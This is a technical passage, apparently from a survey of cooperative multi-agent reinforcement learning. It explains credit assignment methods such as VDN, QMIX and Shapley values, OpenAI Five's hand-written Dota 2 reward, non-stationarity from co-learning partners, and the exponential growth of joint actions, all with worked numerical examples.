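Each hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far. Training adjusts all the parts together so that their sum predicts the team's return, and nobody has to specify how much credit each agent deserves. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part. The method, known as VDN, changes how the agents learn, not the reward they receive. It needs every agent's observations and actions during training, but no simulator for counterfactuals.

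Sunehag and colleagues wanted to solve what they called the *lazy agent* problem. Suppose two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better striker. The result is usually worse when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. The idle cook that Carroll and colleagues found beside a competent partner is a similar case. Better credit assignment may not solve this. Early in training, the team does score more when the weaker player passes, so even a perfect difference reward would discourage that player from shooting.

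The experiments partly support this. Pairs of agents, each seeing only a small area around itself, carried objects through corridors, swapped places or collected fruit. VDN did much better than independent learners or a single central learner. In one task, the team got 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for bringing it back, and each agent's part of the value rose mostly before its own pickups and deliveries. But when the two agents had to share one corridor, plain VDN still produced lazy agents. Giving both agents the same network weights fixed this, since whatever one learned, the other could do too.

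A sum is a restrictive form. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, allowed any combination that satisfies a *monotonicity condition*:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

QMIX requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, Q_tot. When each agent picks its own best action, the agents therefore also choose the best joint action according to Q_tot. QMIX enforces this condition with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state, so QMIX needs the full state during training, in addition to what VDN needs. Like VDN, it leaves the reward unchanged.

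Rashid and colleagues show the difference between VDN and QMIX with a two-agent game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two payoff tables the pair will play. In one table, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the other, the reward is 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The best additive approximation to 0, 1, 1 and 8 is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and VDN learned values close to these. Since 6.5 is less than 7, VDN chose the first table and missed the reward of 8. QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly, because choosing B never lowers the reward, and it learned to get the 8. QMIX cannot represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammate does at the same moment, so it can fail when miscoordination is heavily penalized.

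Zohar and colleagues learn a reward for each agent. They train one small network per agent so that the networks' outputs add up to the team's reward, and use those outputs in value decomposition. This works best when the team's reward is close to a sum of separate contributions.

None of these methods is reliable on every task, and they can fail even on tiny ones. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) tests two agents in a grid world with two locked doors and a single key. Each agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and each gets another 1 once both doors are open. The first agent therefore has to drop the key after using it, and the other agent can't tell that this was a favour. COMA, VDN, QMIX and several other algorithms opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. When each agent could also see its own last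 action, a plain policy-gradient learner began to succeed, although its results varied widely, while COMA and QMIX still failed. The task also involves a delayed reward and a partner that is still learning, so it isn't a clean test of structural credit, but it shows that a method designed for credit assignment can do worse than a simpler one.

### Dividing the reward fairly

Difference rewards need not add up to the team's reward. If two cooks are both essential to a soup worth 20 points, removing either one loses all 20, so each gets a difference reward of 20. If either cook could have made the soup alone, removing one doesn't change the team's reward, so each gets zero.

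The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide it. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and record how much each one adds on arrival. An agent's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i, and v(S) is what that group would earn by itself. In both kitchens, each cook now gets 10. The shares add up to what the full team earns, provided an empty team earns nothing.

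Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because they require v for every possible group of agents, or *coalition*. With n agents there are 2ⁿ coalitions, which means 4 for two agents, 1,024 for ten and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 101. For each one, the designer needs a simulator or a learned model to work out how the team would do with only those agents. Sampling some of the joining orders at random makes the computation feasible but introduces error. Some researchers now ask language models to judge contributions instead. Shapley values can be given to agents as rewards or used inside a critic, which changes the learner rather than the reward.

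A fair share can also be a poor incentive. Suppose a cook can make a simple dish alone for 12 points, or prepare half of a better dish that earns 20 if a partner finishes it. The partner can earn nothing alone and adds nothing to the simple dish. The cook's Shapley value is 12 for the simple dish but only 10 for the better one, the average of 0 when the cook arrives first and 20 when the cook arrives second. A cook rewarded this way would choose the simple dish, and the team would earn 8 fewer points. The difference rewards are 12 and 20, so a cook who received those instead would choose the better dish.

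### A hand-written reward that beat the world champions

In April 2019, an AI system called OpenAI Five defeated the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. The company OpenAI had trained it with a reward that people wrote by hand. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 21 rewarded events, including these:

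| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Spending a second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero in the wrong place |

Every reward except the one for winning or losing shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play. A barracks is nominally worth more than winning the game, but after half an hour it is worth only about 1.3. The designers also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss. They modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledged that its guarantees didn't apply.

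For structural credit, they used a setting called *team spirit*, written τ. If hero i earns ρᵢ from the events above and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0, that hero keeps all 10. With τ at 0.3, the hero gets 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With τ at 1, all five get 2. The designers wanted the heroes to play for the team, which requires a τ of 1, but found that a lower value reduced the variance of the learning signal early in training. They therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 as training progressed.

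The sum example, with five agents, shows why this helps. Each agent's own reward is its choice of 0 or 1. With τ at 1, an agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises its reward by 0.2, and the noise from teammates also has a standard deviation of 0.2. With τ at 0.3, the effect is 0.76 and the noise is 0.06, so the agent needs about 1/160 as many trials to detect the effect equally clearly. In small experiments on the real game, heroes trained with a τ of 0 learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected 1.0 to be best late in training, but these experiments covered only the early part.

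The reward needed little retuning. The researchers say they built it "once at the start of the project", from their own knowledge of the game, and later made minor tweaks when the game changed. But they also list the reward structure among the things they altered as they learned, and they adjusted τ by hand. They added the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map after noticing that all five heroes tended to crowd together, and a later test suggested that the penalty may have been unnecessary. Even so, a few people wrote a workable reward for a very complicated team game without first solving the problem of who deserves credit for a win. They rewarded events they could observe and used τ to control how widely the heroes shared each reward.

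The shaped reward was still only a proxy for winning. While debugging, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the network win about 55% of games against the unmodified version. The change left the shaped reward about the same, which the researchers think is why training had never found the improvement.

In a smaller experiment, they also removed the hand-written bonuses and rewarded the agents only for the result of the game. The agents learned much more slowly but still came to beat a scripted opponent consistently. Evidently, five agents can learn something useful from a single shared result at the end of a long game if they play enough games.

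OpenAI Five trained on a great many games over ten months, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (roughly 7 × 10²² operations). Each update to the network averaged over one to three million time steps, which removes much of the noise from teammates. The researchers later trained a second agent from scratch with the final setup, in two months and with about a fifth of the computing. It won more than 98% of its games against the original. Both agents played in teams of five, where Kuba and colleagues' factor of n − 1 is only 4, so these results don't show whether the same approach would work for a team of 50.

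## Non-stationarity: when the other agents keep changing

The value of an agent's actions can change during training because its teammates are learning too. Su and colleagues give this non-stationarity as one reason hand-designed rewards cannot scale.

For agent i, the other agents are part of the environment. Suppose that they all see the state s and choose independently, following policies π₋ᵢ. If agent i takes action aᵢ, the probability that state s′ comes next is

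Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · T(s′ | s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

The sum runs over every combination of actions a₋ᵢ that the others could take, and T is the true transition rule. Averaging the rewards the same way gives agent i's expected reward. These two averages define an *induced single-agent environment*, which is an ordinary Markov decision process while the others keep their policies fixed. When they learn, π₋ᵢ changes, which changes Tᵢ even though T stays the same. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can then change even if its own policy and the underlying environment do not.

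A small game shows the effect. Two agents simultaneously choose A or B, and both get 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays A with probability 0.8, A is worth 0.8 points on average to the agent and B is worth 0.2. Later in training, the partner plays A with probability 0.3, so A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.7. The agent's best action has changed from A to B, though the reward function is the same. If the agent kept playing A, its average reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and someone watching only that number might well blame the reward function.

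### Four kinds of change

People use "non-stationarity" for several things that call for different responses.

| What changes | Example in the kitchen | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The other agents learn (co-learning) | The other cook starts fetching dishes | Choose the learning algorithm, the size and order of the updates, and who shares which reward |
| The environment itself changes | Soup takes 30 steps to cook instead of 20 | Train in varied kitchens, or detect the change and retrain |
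| New partners appear at deployment | A trained cook meets a person | Choose more varied training partners |
| The training reward changes | The onion bonus fades to zero | Set the schedule, or leave the reward alone |

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the environment from co-learning, which can alter an agent's effective transition rule even if the environment stays the same. Co-learning also depends on what the agent itself does. One cook's behaviour affects what the other learns next, but it has no effect on a stove that has become slower.

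The designer fully controls changes to the training reward, as when OpenAI's researchers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0. But by the time policies meet new partners at deployment, they have usually stopped learning, so a better reward would come too late to help.

### Why the usual proofs fail

Q-learning repeatedly moves its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a single agent in a fixed environment, there is one correct table of values, and the updates provably converge to it if the agent keeps trying every action and its step sizes shrink suitably. When another agent is also learning, the correct table changes during training, which is known as the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best reply changes whenever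 the other adapts.

The Markov property can also fail. In two training runs of the matching game, early luck might lead the partner to play A with probability 0.8 in one run and 0.3 in the other. The same action in the same state then has a different chance of reward in each run, because that chance depends on a learning history that the state does not record. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* gives formal conditions for this failure in terms of "divergent learning paths" and whether an agent can observe the effects of the others' actions.

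Learning can still succeed without the proof, but whether it does depends on the game, the algorithm and how quickly the partners change.

### Old experience goes stale

Many learners store past experience in a *replay memory* and train on random samples from it. This makes better use of the data and stabilizes the training of neural networks, but the memory also contains experience with partners who have since changed. In the matching game, suppose half the stored experience comes from when the partner played A with probability 0.8, and half from later, when the probability is 0.3. The agent's estimates would be 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so it would choose A even though B is now better.

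Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two corrections. The first weights each stored experience by the current probability of the partners' actions divided by their probability when the experience was stored. For the old data in the matching game, the weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 when the partner played A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 when it played B. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 for A and 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 for B, which are the current values. But a few rare experiences can get very large weights and make learning noisy. The researchers capped the weights at 2, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

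The other correction adds a *fingerprint* to each observation, consisting of the training iteration and the rate of random exploration at the time. These two numbers indicate how far the partners' training had progressed, so the network can learn different values for different stages instead of blending them.

They tested both corrections, fingerprints and importance weights, in StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five, with a separate agent for each unit. Agents without replay did worst every time, so even uncorrected, stale experience was better than none. Fingerprints greatly improved results for networks without memory, while the weights helped only slightly. Networks with memory gained less, and in the smaller battle neither correction helped them. These networks could often infer the stage of training from their observations, since teammates who move at random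 are probably still early in training.

### Remedies in the learner

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) surveys remedies including centralised training, models of the other agents' policies, and communication. Almost all change how agents learn and leave the reward unchanged.

MADDPG, which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives each agent a critic Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) that takes all the agents' actions as input during training. In the matching game, this critic learns that two As are worth 1 and an A and a B are worth 0. Those values stay correct however often the partner's habits change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that centralised training "resolves non-stationarity during training".

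In games with more than one step, a critic that is given every agent's current action must still estimate future rewards that depend on changing policies. Suppose the pair plays the matching game twice and the agent always chooses A. A match in the first round is worth 1 + 0.8γ if the partner plays A in the second with probability 0.8, but 1 + 0.3γ if that probability is 0.3. Even a perfect critic would not stop the agent's best action from changing when the partner's policy changes, because the agent has to choose without seeing the partner's move.

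In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) compared independent Q-learners with a central learner that keeps one table of joint actions. Two predators chased two prey on a grid. The central learner's predators coordinated no more than the independent ones. In a variant where both predators acted on the best joint action, capture time fell by 42% on a small grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina. On a larger grid the variant did not help, mostly because the agents had never tried the best joint action. One predator could catch prey alone, so the task rewarded coordination only weakly.

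Slower or staggered updates can help agents coordinate. Suppose the agent and its partner need to choose the same action, but the agent mostly plays B and its partner mostly plays A. If both switch to the best reply at once, they swap actions and still don't match, and they can keep swapping forever. If only one switches, they match immediately.

Small steps can also solve this, even if both agents update at the same time. If the agent plays A with probability p and its partner plays A with probability q, the expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its slope is 2q − 1 for the agent and 2p − 1 for the partner. Suppose they start at p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, and each agent moves by a tenth of its slope at every step. After four steps, p is just above 0.5 and q is about 0.71. From then on, both slopes are positive, so both agents move towards A.

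PPO limits the size of its steps by *clipping*. Once an update has changed the probability of a sampled action by a set fraction, often 20%, the learner gains nothing by moving it further in the same direction. If clipping worked as a strict limit, a partner would need five updates to cut its probability of playing A from 0.8 to 0.3, which would give the agent some time to adapt. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues found that independent learners without clipping did badly on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate did not produce the same gains, so clipping seems to do more than slow the agents down. The researchers suggest that it blocks especially harmful updates.

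An agent that trains with one partner may learn a convention that nobody else follows. Training with varied partners gives it a reason to pay attention to how each one behaves. Suppose the agent earns one point whenever it matches its partner's move, and half of its partners play A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.3. Always choosing A earns 0.55 points per round on average. If the agent stays with each partner for many rounds, it can earn 0.63 by copying the partner's previous move, and more by estimating the partner's habits over a longer period.

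*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studies teams that must work with unfamiliar teammates whose policies the designer doesn't control. Critics that also received those teammates' histories during training performed at least as well as critics given only the learning agents' histories. The extra information helps with training, but the designer still has to guess what kinds of partner the agents will meet later.

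### Is the problem overstated?

In a team with a shared reward, a change that helps one agent also helps its partners. This makes co-learning much less disruptive than the general theory suggests. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, prove a result for games that have some function Ψ of the joint policy such that

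Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Ψ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every change of its policy from π′ᵢ to πᵢ. Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected return. These games are called *Markov potential games*, but their potential has nothing to do with the state scores that designers use for shaping. If all agents share one reward, Ψ is simply the team's return.

In *independent policy gradient*, each agent adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its own return. In a Markov potential game, these adjustments together make one uphill step on the potential function Ψ. The agents therefore reach an ε-Nash policy, where no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone, within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If they must estimate the directions from samples, the bound is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

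The guarantee also requires very small steps and agents that see the full state. With two agents, six actions each and γ = 0.99, the theorem's step size is about 0.00000004. The agents may still reach a poor equilibrium. If matching on B gave only half a point, two agents who both played B would still have no reason to change alone.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) proves convergence results for games where the environment itself reacts to the agents' policies. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers games where the equation above holds only approximately. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the part of the error bound that shrinks with training time T falls roughly as T^(−1/4). If they update at every step, it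 falls as T^(−2/15). Halving it takes 16 times as much training in the first case and about 180 times as much in the second. These are upper bounds on the error, so constant updating may not be that much slower in practice.

Convergence is harder to prove when agents see only part of the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves it for such agents, but assumes that no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations. That assumption fails in a kitchen where one cook can block another. Outside potential games, agents may not converge at all. Etesami cites games constructed by Mazumdar and colleagues in which policy gradient may fail to converge to an equilibrium even when it starts near one.

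Experiments also support the objection. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues compared independent PPO (IPPO), where each agent's critic receives only local observations, with published results for multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), whose critic receives information about the whole game. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) then tested both methods themselves in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. The table gives median win rates in percent on some of the harder StarCraft maps.

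| Map | IPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | MAPPO, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | IPPO, Yu and colleagues | MAPPO, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 27 marines against 30 | not listed | not listed | 69.5 | 93.8 |

IPPO's large lead in the earlier comparison disappeared once Yu and colleagues tuned MAPPO, but IPPO still did about as well on most maps. MAPPO was clearly ahead in the battle with 27 agents. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, where players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 and MAPPO 23.89. With five, IPPO fell to 20.75 and MAPPO only to 23.04.

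More recent results are mixed too. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, IPPO beat MAPPO in three scenarios, and the benefit of a central critic depended on the task.

The agents in both StarCraft studies were "independent" only in a limited sense, because they shared one set of network weights and so were all changing in the same way. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) counts IPPO with shared weights as a form of centralised training for this reason.

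The benchmarks may also be relatively easy. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained IPPO and MAPPO agents without shared weights in 37 scenarios. Agents with memory did significantly better than those without it in only 16, even though the field studies coordination with limited information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft battles split difficult simultaneous choices into a series of easier ones. High scores there show that co-learning is often manageable, but they are weaker evidence about tasks that need precise joint timing.

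When independent learners fail, their partners' changing policies are only one possible cause. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* lists four others, including randomness in the environment, partners' exploration and the choice between several equilibria. For instance, a good action can look bad because the partner was exploring when the agent tried it.

### Fixed rewards with moving partners

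In the matching game, one point for a match describes the task correctly throughout training, even though the partner's learning changes what each action is worth. Rewriting the reward wouldn't remove the need to follow the partner.

However, a fixed shaping bonus can go out of date. Suppose the designer sees the partner favoring A early on and gives the agent an extra 0.5 points whenever it plays A. While the partner plays A with probability 0.8, the bonus does no harm. When that probability falls to 0.3, A earns an average of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points and B earns 0.7, so the agent chooses A although B is more likely to match. In longer games, potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves each agent's best replies unchanged.

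The same bonus can also make learning more stable if both agents receive it. A match on A then gives each agent 1.5 points, and a match on B gives each 1. Both are still equilibria, but the agents are more likely to settle on A early and then stop changing. A hand-written reward can therefore reduce non-stationarity, as long as it encourages the agents to adopt the same convention.

Separate rewards can keep agents from settling on fixed policies. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states in which one agent earns 2 points per step in the first state and the other earns 2 per step in the second. Each agent picks 0 or 1, and the state switches if their choices differ. Whatever one agent always does, the other can respond by steering the game to its own preferred state, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If a designer gives teammates individual bonuses that conflict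 like this, the teammates may keep adapting to each other indefinitely, even if the original task had a shared reward.

Su and colleagues suggest having a language model revise the reward during training. This could correct an outdated bonus, but each revision also changes what every agent is trying to learn. Time-varying potentials at least preserve the task's equilibria, whereas rewards learned alongside the policies can oscillate with them. The adaptation experiment that Su and colleagues propose would not settle whether co-learning makes fixed rewards fail, because the original agents are learning in every condition. A more direct test would keep one hand-written reward and compare agents whose partners are frozen with agents whose partners are still learning.

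## The exponential growth of joint actions, and when it matters

Even if its members' policies stopped changing, a large team could still be hard to train, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If n agents have k actions each, they have kⁿ joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and an eleventh agent would bring the number to almost 49 million. Su and colleagues argue that this growth makes rewards for large teams nearly impossible to visualise, debug or shape, and makes sparse rewards exponentially harder to discover.

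"Exponential complexity" can refer to four different things here:

- the size of a table with one entry for every joint action;
- the number of trials the agents need in order to learn;
- the chance that exploring agents come across the reward at all;
- the work of writing the reward function.

Only a table of joint-action values always grows exponentially with the number of agents, and learners can usually do without one. For each state, a central Q-learner for ten agents with five actions each needs 9,765,625 entries, while ten independent learners need 50 in total. A neural network that estimates the value of joint actions can take the ten choices as input instead of storing an entry for each combination, but its values for combinations the agents have never tried are guesses.

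### All or nothing

Suppose that n agents each choose 0 or 1 once, and the team gets 1 point if they all choose 1, and 0 points otherwise. If each agent chooses at random, the team gets the point with probability 1/2ⁿ.

| Agents | Joint actions | Chance of the reward in one random trial | Random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,100 |
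| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 1 in a million | about 3.1 million |

If nobody knows which combination of actions is rewarded, smarter search barely helps, because each failed trial rules out only one combination. With twenty agents that have two actions each, a central learner that never repeats a combination still needs about half a million trials on average.

The game with the additive reward from the credit assignment example has as many joint actions as the all-or-nothing game, but a central learner needs only 21 trials for twenty agents, because every switch from 0 to 1 gains the team a point. In the all-or-nothing game, a switch changes the reward only if the other nineteen agents have already chosen 1.

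The same contrast holds when rewards are noisy. Xu, Nguyen and Chang (2026), in *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification*, study teams that must find their best few joint actions. Without assumptions about how actions combine, the number of trials has to grow with the number of joint actions. For example, two drugs that are each safe can be toxic together, so testing them separately isn't enough. If the reward is a sum of individual contributions, the growth is only polynomial. Removing communication matters much less, because even agents that see neither their teammates' actions nor their rewards need only about four times as many trials, provided they can agree on a schedule beforehand.

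### A bonus for each correct choice

A designer who knows that 1 is the right choice can add a small bonus b for each agent that picks it. Each agent can then compare its two actions by its own bonus, whatever its teammates do, so two trials are enough. The bonus makes the game easy without changing the number of joint actions.

The designer can fade the bonus out once the team reward is frequent enough to learn from. This is the case when each agent picks 1 with probability 0.9, since ten agents then succeed together 35% of the time and twenty agents 12% of the time.

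The result depends on whether the designer rewards the right actions. While its nine teammates choose at random, an agent that picks 1 instead of 0 raises the team's expected reward by only 1/512, so a mistaken bonus of 0.002 for picking 0 outweighs that gain. If only one agent has the mistaken bonus, the team can recover, because the other nine learn to pick 1 and the last agent then gains almost a full point by switching. If two agents have it, neither can gain by switching alone, and both may keep picking 0.

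In a one-step game, a designer who knows every correct choice could program the agents instead of training them. Shaping is more useful when the designer knows only part of the answer. The researchers who trained the Overcooked agents knew that onions belong in the pot, but left the agents to learn how to move around the kitchen.

Writing a reward doesn't have to take exponentially more work as agents are added, because a reward function is a rule. "Return 1 if every agent chose 1" takes one line of code for two agents or two thousand. The bonuses need at most a list of n correct choices. *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016) points out that an unrestricted game's payoffs do take exponentially long to describe. For ten agents with five actions each, that could mean 9,765,625 unrelated numbers. Neither a person nor a language model could work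 those out from a short description of the goal.

Su and colleagues' argument is stronger for debugging, since a loophole may appear only when several agents act in a particular combination. Ten agents with five actions each have 1,125 combinations of two agents' actions, 15,000 combinations of three, and 9,765,625 of all ten. Nobody can check them all by hand, but a reward written by a model needs the same checks.

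### A gradient that is usually zero

Policy-gradient learners meet the all-or-nothing problem in another form. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proved that the chance of a gradient step in the right direction can fall as 0.5ᴺ, where N is the number of agents. Their proof makes these assumptions:

- Each agent has two actions, and chooses 1 with probability θᵢ = 0.5.
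- The game lasts one step, and the reward R is 1 if every agent chooses 1 and 0 otherwise.
- The learner estimates the gradient from a single trial and subtracts no baseline.

Agent i's estimate is then

R · [aᵢ/θᵢ − (1 − aᵢ)/(1 − θᵢ)].

At θᵢ = 0.5, this estimate is 2R if the agent chose 1 and −2R if it chose 0. Since R is zero unless every agent chose 1, the estimate is zero in almost every trial. All the agents choose 1 with probability 0.5ᴺ, and when they do, every agent moves in the right direction.

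(The proposition as printed pays the team whenever all the choices match, but the proof uses the reward above. If the agents also earned a point for all choosing 0, the true gradient at θᵢ = 0.5 would be zero, and there would be no right direction.)

A failed trial therefore leaves the policies unchanged rather than pushing them the wrong way. Larger batches help teams of moderate size. Lowe and colleagues mostly used batches of 1,024 episodes. In the all-or-nothing game, a batch that size contains at least one success 63% of the time with ten agents, but only 0.1% of the time with twenty.

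The 0.5ᴺ figure also assumes that the learner uses no baseline. Suppose the learner subtracts a small constant from every reward. Each failed trial then pushes the agents away from the actions they just took, which is the right direction overall if more of them chose 0 than 1. With ten agents, this raises the chance of a step in the right direction from 0.1% to 38%, although it gives them no more information about the reward.

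Lowe and colleagues also calculate the signal-to-noise ratio, which is a better measure. Without a baseline, it falls roughly as 0.5^(N/2), so the number of trials needed for a reliable estimate grows roughly as 2ᴺ. By contrast, if the learner subtracts the average reward under the additive reward, ten agents step in the right direction after 75% of single trials and don't move after the rest.

MADDPG's central critics remove much of the noise from teammates, but they can't learn about a reward that no agent has found. Their benefit also shrank with larger teams in one of Lowe and colleagues' tests, a navigation task. With three agents, the average distance from a landmark was 1.77 with central critics and 1.86 with independent ones. With six agents, both averaged about 3.35, though the agents trained with central critics still collided less often.

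### Exploring better than at random

Independent random choices are a pessimistic model of exploration. If all the agents based their choice on one shared coin flip, they would find the all-or-nothing reward half the time, however many agents there were. This works only because the right choice is the same for every agent.

In longer tasks, agents can also learn from what they see before any reward arrives. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), agents received a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else, with no task-specific bonuses. The goal-reaching method did better than MASER, an algorithm built for sparse rewards, and the researchers think effective exploration was one reason.

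*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) adds an exploration reward instead. It rewards each agent according to how much its observations affect the likelihood of the team's joint observation, so that agents look for new combinations and don't duplicate each other's exploration. Agents learned faster with it in continuous tasks with sparse rewards. This reward was still designed by hand, but designing it didn't require knowing the right joint action. Neither method would help much in the one-step game, where there is nothing to observe along the way.

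### Hard with only two agents

Planning for a team can be very hard even when the team has few joint actions. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) considers agents that share a reward but each see only their own observations. The planner knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly, so there is nothing to learn. It only has to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total within a fixed number of steps.

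An agent's policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations it might see. Suppose an agent acts five times, choosing between two actions each time, and gets one of two observations between actions. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 sequences, so it has 2³¹ possible policies, or about 2.1 billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies, even though they have only four joint actions at each step.

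Bernstein and colleagues proved that this planning problem is *NEXP-complete* for two or more agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. The doubly exponential worst case that Amato describes is likely but unproved. For a single agent that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

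The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can cover a huge grid so that neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the game, the environment shows each agent one random square, and each agent names a tile for its square without knowing which square the other agent saw. The agents lose a point if their answers break a rule, such as by naming different tiles for the same square. To never lose a point, both agents need policies that describe the same valid tiling of the entire grid.

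The reward in this game is accurate and easy to compute, since a program only has to check four conditions. Better shaping can't remove the difficulty in general. Writing a shaping reward and then solving the shaped game would solve the original problem, so the two steps can't both be quick for every game.

This is a worst-case result about exactly optimal policies, and many practical tasks are easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of decentralised problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time. They also found that letting agents communicate didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered.

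### Learning an equilibrium without trying every combination

How much experience agents need to learn an equilibrium depends on the kind of equilibrium. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved that when agents' rewards can differ in any way, the number of payoff queries needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. Each query reveals the payoffs of one joint action. Song, Mei and Bai (2021) point out in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* that this holds even if the game lasts one step, each player has two actions and the payoffs contain no noise. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) had already proved an exponential bound for a stricter kind of approximate equilibrium.

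*Coarse correlated equilibria* are much easier to learn. In them, agents can coordinate through a shared random signal, as drivers do with a traffic light. A joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent would gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow a policy of its own. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do many other joint policies.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, showed how to learn such an equilibrium within about

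H⁵SA/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and ε is the most that any agent could still gain by deviating. A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. For ten agents with five actions each, A is 5, whereas earlier bounds contained the full 9,765,625.

Each agent learns separately:

1. For every state and step, it keeps one estimate of the return it can expect from there. It keeps no values for joint actions.
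2. It chooses among its own actions with a *bandit algorithm*, which learns from the reward of whichever action it took. In V-learning, the feedback is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
3. The bandit algorithm does nearly as well on average as the best fixed action in hindsight, even if an adversary sets the rewards. The guarantee therefore survives teammates that keep changing.

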